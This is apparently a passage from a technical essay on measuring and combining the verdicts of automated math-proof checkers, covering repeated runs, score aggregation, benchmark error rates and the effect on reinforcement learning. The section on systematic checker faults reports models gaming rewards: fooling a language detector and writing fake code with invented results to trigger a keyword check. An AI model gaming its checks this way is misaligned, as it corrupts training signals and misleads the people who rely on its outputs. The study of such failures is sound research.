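In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, so the formula overestimates how often correct proofs are rejected. Judging from its scores on Hard2Verify, GPT-5 mini rejected about 5% of correct steps and about 18% of fully correct solutions. The solutions average 9.3 steps, so if false alarms were independent, it would have rejected about 39% of the fully correct ones. Fully correct solutions may be shorter than average, but they would need to average about four steps to explain the gap. More likely, many of the false alarms occurred in the same solutions, or in solutions that had a real error elsewhere.

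Rejecting a proof if any step is flagged makes it easier to catch proofs with several errors. If a proof has three wrong steps and the checker catches each with probability 70%, it misses all three less than 3% of the time. But false alarms can also hide missed errors. If a 30-step proof has one wrong step and the checker misses it, a false-alarm rate of 2% still gives a 44% chance that the checker flags at least one of the 29 correct steps and rejects the proof. The verdict is right, but an author who rewrites only the flagged steps leaves the error in place.

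### Asking more than once

One can run a checker several times and reject the proof after a single objection. If one run misses a share *m* of wrong proofs and rejects a share *f* of correct ones, *k* independent runs miss *m*ᵏ and reject 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ. The main alternative is to go by the majority of runs. For a checker that misses 40% of wrong proofs and rejects 10% of correct ones, the two rules give:

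| Runs | One objection rejects: wrong proofs missed | One objection rejects: correct proofs rejected | Majority: wrong proofs missed | Majority: correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| 3 | 6% | 27% | 35% | 3% |
| 9 | 0.03% | 61% | 27% | 0.1% |

Majority voting reduces both kinds of error only if the checker is right more than half the time about each proof. If a single run catches a subtle error 30% of the time, a majority of nine runs catches it only 10% of the time. Rejecting the proof if any of the nine runs objects would catch it 96% of the time.

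In experiments, majority voting did little to improve error detection. Pandit and colleagues took the majority of up to 16 quick runs of gpt-oss-20B, a small open-weight model, and its score hardly changed. Letting the model reason for longer in a single run raised its score from 59.7 to 70.9. Huang, Tang and colleagues also found that majority voting barely helped on Olympiad solutions, while rejecting a solution after one objection kept improving the results as they added runs (*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, 2025).

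The paper's best method first checks the whole proof, then has the model concentrate on each half, then on each quarter, and stops at the first objection. These three rounds need at most seven queries. With GPT-5 mini on 1,000 solutions, the method raised the share of flawed solutions rejected from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of correct solutions accepted from 92% to 85%.

The formulas for repeated runs fail when the runs make the same mistakes. Suppose a checker misses 40% of wrong proofs in one run, half because it never notices their errors and half by bad luck. Repetition removes only the bad luck, so nine runs still miss about 20% of wrong proofs instead of the 0.03% given by the formulas. The errors in research papers that Barkallah and colleagues still missed after eight runs may be ones the checker never notices.

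Using different models helps less than adding the same number of independent votes would. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of checkers that supply training rewards, and cite one in which the votes of nine frontier models were worth about as much as two independent votes. This corresponds to a correlation ρ of about 0.44 between any two models, by the usual formula for the effective number of votes among *k* equally correlated ones, *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

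False alarms can also recur across repeated checks. A checker that doesn't recognize a field's convention will probably flag the same correct step every time. Repeating the check then does little further harm, but a majority vote won't remove the false alarm.

### Combining scores

Some checkers return a score for each step instead of a yes or no. An early system that turned such scores into a score for the whole proof was NLProofS, by Yang, Deng and Chen (2022), in *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search*. One model proposes steps, and a separate verifier rates each between 0 and 1. Given facts score 1. If a step *s* derives a conclusion *u* from premises *v*₁ to *v*ₗ, then

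score(*u*) = min(score(*s*), score(*v*₁), …, score(*v*ₗ)).

The proof's score is therefore that of its lowest-scoring step. If the three steps about Charlie scored 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90, the proof would score 0.90. NLProofS uses these scores to search for better proofs. It keeps proposing steps, and replaces an existing step when a new one gives the same conclusion a higher score. During the search, a step's score is the average of the verifier's rating and the likelihood that the proposing model assigned to the step.

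The verifier's ratings helped much more on one task than on the other. On EntailmentBank, a collection of proofs written by experts, each problem came with 25 sentences, some of them irrelevant. NLProofS reproduced the expert's entire proof in 33.3% of cases with the ratings and 31.9% without them. On the open-world ProofWriter data, the system tried to prove both a statement and its negation, then compared the two scores. The ratings raised the share of right answers there from 67.0% to 99.3%. The model that proposed steps had trained only on valid proofs, so without the verifier it often gave bad proofs high scores too.

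Yang and colleagues call the minimum just one simple option and leave others for future work. One is to multiply the step scores, as Entailer did. The two rules can rank proofs differently:

| Proof | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 30 steps that each score 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| 3 steps that score 0.99, 0.99 and 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

If the scores are accurate probabilities and the steps are independent, the product is the probability that every step is right. The minimum is only an upper limit on that probability. If the steps may not be independent, that probability could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.98 for the longer proof. The minimum is useful for finding the step to look at first, but it can make a long proof look much safer than it is. The product can also mislead, because few models' scores are accurate probabilities, and because multiplying from conclusion to conclusion counts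 a step twice if two later steps use it.

### Weighing the objections

A second model can instead decide which objections matter, as in Barkallah and colleagues' calibrator. Suppose it dismisses 80% of the false alarms and, by mistake, 10% of the justified objections. A false-alarm rate of 2% per step then falls to 0.4%, and the share of correct 30-step proofs that are rejected drops from 45% to 11%. But a checker that caught 90% of errors would now catch 81%.

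This seems a good tradeoff, but the second model may make the same mistakes as the first. It also can't find an unflagged error unless it reads the proof.

### What a full set of passes leaves open

Even a checker that is right about every step can pass a proof that fails as a whole. For example, if a theory says that friendly people are helpful and helpful people are friendly, then "Erin is friendly, so she is helpful" and "Erin is helpful, so she is friendly" are both valid steps, but together they do not prove that she is either. A program can detect such a circle by tracing every premise back to the given facts.

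A proof can also leave out a case. Pandit and colleagues describe an Olympiad solution that wrote a number as an integer *m* plus a remainder β, then covered only odd *m* and large β. Human annotators noticed that it ignored even *m* with β below 1/3, but the open-weight model Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step. In another solution, the author model proved an equation at a single point and then used it as if it held everywhere, and Seed-OSS-36B accepted that too. Every step within a case can be right even when another case is missing, so the checker needs a separate question about whether the cases cover everything.

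A proof may have only valid steps and still establish a different theorem from the one requested. Suppose someone asks for a proof that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and the model proves that infinitely many primes are odd. Formal proofs have the same weakness. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks of formal proofs that listed 4,833 problems, including statements that were vacuous and others that nobody could prove.

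A false premise can support a whole series of valid steps, as the assumption about the Gaussian free field did. The checker may also accept the same false premise as the author. In Hard2Verify, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in other models' solutions. GPT-5 also caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, so part of the reason may be that Gemini's errors were harder to see. Still, Gemini accepted 93% of its own correct steps and only 85% of GPT-5's.

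A verified proof doesn't show how the model reached its answer, because a rationalization written afterward could have exactly the same wording as a record of the actual reasoning.

### Measuring a checker against known answers

Measuring a checker's error rates requires proofs whose errors are already known. Accuracy alone is misleading if most of the proofs are correct. A common remedy is to measure separately the share of correct items accepted, *a*, and the share of wrong items rejected, *b*. Balanced accuracy is their average, (*a* + *b*)/2. Balanced F1 is 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), which is low if either share is low. A checker that accepts everything has a balanced accuracy of 50% and a balanced F1 of 0.

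Hard2Verify uses both measures. Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems from ten recent competitions and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions. Annotators, most of them with advanced degrees in mathematics, labeled 1,080 steps correct and 780 incorrect, in over 500 hours of work. A step had to be justified as well as true. The researchers then tested 29 checkers on three tasks: labeling each step, judging whole solutions by the all-steps rule, and naming the first wrong step. These are some of the balanced accuracies, in percent:

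| Checker | Each step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5 | 89.7 | 70.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4 | 85.7 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.1 | 83.9 | 64.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 75.2 | 83.9 | 46.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6 | 78.2 | 53.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.3 | 57.0 | 49.4 |

Whole-solution scores were the highest because a checker can reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason. gpt-oss-20B tied with its larger version on whole solutions but was far behind at finding the first error. The weakest checkers failed by accepting nearly everything. Judging from its scores, Llama accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 10% of the wrong ones.

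Models were often better at finding the first error when they labeled every step and a program picked out the first one marked wrong than when they were asked for it directly. Balanced accuracy on this task rose from 52.5% to 66.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 70.6% to 76.7% for GPT-5.

These scores are from 2025, and newer models do better, as Barkallah and colleagues' results on the same benchmark suggest.

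Arkoudas and Batzoglou have models check 200 equational proofs, in which each line replaces an expression with an equal one. They corrupted about half of the proofs, so always giving the same verdict scores only about 50%. Models must also justify their verdicts, which reduces the credit they get for guessing.

Overall accuracy can hide a checker's failure to find errors. Of the 300 longer propositional proofs with little nesting, only 53 contain an error, so always answering "correct" would score 82%. The table therefore lists missed errors and false alarms separately. Most of the false-alarm rates are calculated from the published accuracies.

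| Model | Correct proofs rejected | Flawed proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected with the error located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2% | 0% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4% | 2% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4% | 9% | 75% |
| GPT-5.1 | 9% | 2% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 9% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 0% | 2% |

DeepSeek V3, an older model, rejected all 300 proofs, so it caught every flawed one. However, it almost never located the error. GPT-5.2 rejected 91% of the flawed proofs but located the error in only 64%.

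#### Errors in the answer key

Human labels also contain errors, which limit how well a good checker can be measured. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges grade 5,062 generated proofs, about a tenth of them twice. The two grades matched 90.4% of the time. If each judge errs independently with probability *p*, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so 0.904 = (1 − *p*)² + *p*², which gives *p* ≈ 5%.

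GPT-5 agreed with the human labels 90.8% of the time. If 5% of those labels were wrong and GPT-5's errors were unrelated to them, its true accuracy would be about 95%. Both this calculation and the 5% estimate assume that errors are independent, which is doubtful. Most disagreements between judges came from overlooked errors, and two judges can overlook the same subtle error. If they do, they agree, and the 5% estimate is too low.

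Huang and colleagues reviewed cases where their method rejected a solution that the answer key called correct. Of 20 such rejections by GPT-5, nine identified a critical error that the graders had missed, nine identified a minor error, and two were baseless. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 were baseless. An answer key can therefore be accurate enough to test a weak checker but not a strong one.

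### When a rejection counts as an error

Checkers are also used to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the answers the checker accepts more likely. If every rejection counts as an error, training discourages correct answers that the checker wrongly rejected. *TinyV* (2025) reports that 38.5% of the answers a rule-based checker rejected in one mathematics dataset were correct. Gupta and Joshi attribute most of these wrong rejections to differences in language, formatting or notation. Having a small model re-examine the rejections raised the trained model's average score from 51.8 to 54.5.

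If a checker's errors are random, their effect on training depends on how much more often it rewards correct proofs than wrong ones. This difference is *J* = 1 − *f* − *m*, where *f* is the probability that it rejects a correct proof and *m* is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If *J* is positive, the model still learns, but more slowly than with a perfect checker. If *J* is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is negative, training favors wrong proofs. A checker that rejects 45% of correct proofs and accepts 5% of wrong ones has a *J* of 0.5, so training gets half the signal.

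Missed errors do more harm than false alarms at the same *J*. Gupta and Joshi review an experiment with generated code in which a model scored 20.8 after training with a clean reward. With a checker whose *J* was 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most of the checker's errors were false alarms and 14.6 when most were missed errors.

Systematic errors are different, because the model can learn to avoid or exploit them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and built specific faults into the checker:

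- When the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, the model learned to avoid the format. This delayed learning but had little effect on the final score.
- When it rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. Another model, OLMo, fooled the language detector by inserting repetitive words.
- When it accepted answers that were only roughly right, nearly every answer soon earned a reward, and progress stopped at a lower level.
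- When it accepted anything containing the word "python", the model learned to write fake code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell to almost zero.

False alarms can also stop learning altogether. If the checker rejects every answer on some topic, the model gets no useful signal there.

These tasks have short answers, so the results may not carry over exactly to proofs. By analogy, a model trained with a checker that wrongly rejects proofs by contradiction would probably stop writing them. Checkers that score single steps can also reward style. When researchers trained a model with such a checker and then rephrased its solutions, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared.

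False alarms may be most common on hard problems, where correct answers are rarest. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a checker working without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems but 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter. If only one of a model's eight attempts at a hard problem is correct and the checker rejects it, all eight get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.

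Checker errors also distort benchmark scores. If a checker rejects a fraction *f* of correct proofs and accepts a fraction *m* of incorrect ones, a system whose true share of correct proofs is *c* gets a measured score of (1 − *f*)*c* + *m*(1 − *c*). With *f* = 30% and *m* = 5%, true scores of 80% and 60% appear as 57% and 44%. The gap between the systems is multiplied by *J* = 1 − *f* − *m*, so it shrinks from 20 points to 13. Subtracting *m* from the measured score and dividing by *J* recovers the true score, but only if the checker's error rates are the same for both systems.

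The all-steps rule, which accepts a proof only if every step passes, often gives lower scores to systems that write more steps. Suppose two systems write only correct proofs, one in 10 steps and the other in 30. If the checker wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, independently of one another, the rule accepts about 82% of the first system's proofs and 55% of the second's. The 27-point gap is due entirely to the number of steps.

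### What to report

A single pass rate hides most of this. Here is a better format, with invented numbers:

| Depth | Proofs | Verified | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 400 | 91% | 2% | 7% |
| 4–6 | 400 | 74% | 6% | 20% |
| 7–10 | 200 | 48% | 9% | 43% |

A reader given only a pass rate might think 52% of the deepest proofs are wrong, although the checks refuted only 9%. The report should also include the rule for combining steps, the number of runs, how the system handles objections, and whether it assumes an open or closed world. For a closed world, it should also give the number of verified proofs that rely on a negated condition that nobody checked against the full theory.

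The false-alarm rate and the missed-error rate belong next to the table, with the number of steps used to estimate each. If a checker wrongly rejected 5 of 500 correct steps, its measured false-alarm rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. If errors are independent, the checker could reject anywhere from 9% to 50% of correct 30-step proofs.

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both rates on the model's own outputs, at the start and end of training, because the rates change as the model improves. In one study they cite, the share of wrong answers that a checker caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger. They also ask for the checker's exact version and settings, and for the share of its responses that were unusable. Settings alone can make a large difference. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between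 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers.
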